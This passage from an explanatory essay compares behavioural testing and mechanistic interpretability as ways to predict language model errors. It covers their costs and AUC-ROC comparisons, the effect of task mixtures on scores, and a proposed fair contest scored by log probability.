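Identical outputs can also have different causes, as with the natural and induced loops that repeated the same text. The same is true of correct answers. *The Dichotomy Between Pattern Recognition and Step-by-Step Reasoning*, a 2026 paper, compared models that wrote down the state of a problem after every step with models that rarely did. When the researchers disturbed the reasoning, the second group tended to reach correct answers through incorrect steps. A test that marks only final answers would count these as successes, although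 the answers depended little on the reasoning shown.

Testers can separate some causes of error without access to the weights. *Localising Errors in Language Model Inference* (Boman, 2026) divides the process of producing an answer into stages and proposes changing one at a time. For a letter-counting error, a tester could supply a correct list of the letters, then a list with one mistake. If the first reduces errors and the second increases them, the model is using the list. The paper reports no experiments. Boman also warns that reducing errors by changing one stage doesn't prove that the stage was their only cause. Interventions on attention heads have the same limitation.

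### Comparing the two approaches

Behavioural testing takes fewer resources than studying a model's mechanisms, and researchers have used it to make predictions for far more tasks. Predictions from mechanisms can be more specific, however.

| | Behavioural testing | Predictions from mechanisms |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | Four seconds to fit the ability-based predictor for one model, after rating and running the questions | About a researcher-day to interpret one circuit in a small sparse model |
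| Coverage | 63 tasks in one study, including closed models | Usually one task at a time, in models with open weights |
| Specificity | Mostly right or wrong, sometimes the likely kind of error | Sometimes the exact wrong output, as with the bracket circuit |
| New conditions | AUC-ROC fell from 0.84 to 0.75 on new benchmarks | Counterfactual simulation beat confidence in most settings, but failed between some sets of coding problems |

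The ability-based predictor needs little computation even compared with other behavioural methods. The fine-tuned Llama, by contrast, took 300 hours on a graphics processor for each model it made predictions about. *Scales++* (2025) uses similar ratings to choose smaller sets of test questions, which could also reduce the computation needed for the first stage.

The prediction scores can't show which approach predicts better, because the two approaches were tested on different kinds of questions. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) used internal vectors to predict whether two Qwen mathematics models would solve mathematics problems, before they wrote their answers, with AUC-ROC scores of 0.71 to 0.85. The ability-based predictor scored 0.84 on familiar tasks, with questions on dozens of subjects.

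The mixture of tasks matters because a predictor can get a high score just by identifying which tasks are hard. Suppose half of the questions come from a task on which the model is right 90% of the time, and half from one on which it is right 30% of the time. A predictor that uses only the task a question belongs to has an AUC-ROC of 0.81, even though it does no better than chance within either task. Some of the 0.84 may come from such differences in difficulty between tasks, which could not have helped in tests on a single task. Campos and colleagues saw a similar effect with predictors that use a model's internal vectors.

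The baselines also differ. Counterfactual simulation's average improvement was measured against confidence scores and ordinary probes, while the ability-based predictor was compared with predictors that take the question as input. A larger gain may mean less if it was measured against a weaker baseline.

Differences in error rates also make the results harder to compare. Huang, Tao and colleagues tested on equal numbers of right and wrong answers, whereas the 15 models rated by ability got between 10% and 84% of questions right. AUC-ROC doesn't depend directly on the share of errors, but the usefulness of a warning does, as with the loop detector's false alarms.

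Microsoft's article *ADeLe* reports that predictions from the ability ratings are about 88% accurate on new tasks for models such as GPT-4o. This figure appears to be GPT-4o's AUC-ROC of 0.88, which comes from familiar tasks and isn't the percentage of predictions that are right.

### What a fair contest would require

A fair contest would give two teams the same model and the same amount of researchers' time, computing power and model runs. One team could examine the weights, while the other could use only inputs and outputs, including output probabilities. The number of runs matters because counterfactual simulation runs the model many times for each prediction. With the same number of runs, the behavioural team could reword each question and see whether the answer changed.

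The contest could then work like this:

1. Both teams study the model on the same practice questions.
2. An independent group writes new questions, some similar to the practice set and some from changed conditions.
3. Before anyone runs the model on these questions, each team registers a probability for every answer the model might give.
4. The independent group runs the model and scores the predictions by the logarithm of the probability given to its actual answer.

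This scoring rewards predicting the exact wrong answer. Suppose both teams give the model an 80% chance of getting 226 − 68 wrong. The behavioural team divides that 80% equally among ten plausible wrong answers, so each gets 8%. The other team has found that the relevant neurons also promote 168, and gives that answer 50%. If the model answers 168, the behavioural team scores ln 0.08, or about −2.5, and the other team scores ln 0.5, or about −0.7. They would score equally if the contest recorded only whether the model's answer was right or wrong.

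Predicting the specific wrong answer matters only if the tasks have many possible wrong answers. The name task has only two names to choose from, so predicting an error already determines which one the model will choose. Rare failures should have a separate round, because a random set of questions would contain few of them. In that round, each team could nominate 100 inputs on which it expects the model to fail and predict the wrong answers. The team with more correct predictions would win.

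A third entry should combine the best predictions from both teams. If it does no better than the behavioural team alone, knowing the mechanism has not improved the forecast, even if predictions based on it are accurate on their own.

No known study meets all these conditions. Huang, Tao and colleagues came closest, but they predicted only whether answers were right, did not give every method the same number of runs, and included no predictor based on prompt wording. Gao and colleagues named a wrong output in advance for their bracket model, but no behavioural team competed with them.

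Researchers could run part of this comparison now with few resources. Llama-3-8B-Instruct has open weights, and researchers have already located intermediate results in it for five tasks. They could rate the same prompts by the abilities each requires, fit a predictor to those ratings and the model's confidence, and test whether adding counterfactual simulation improves the predictor's forecasts.
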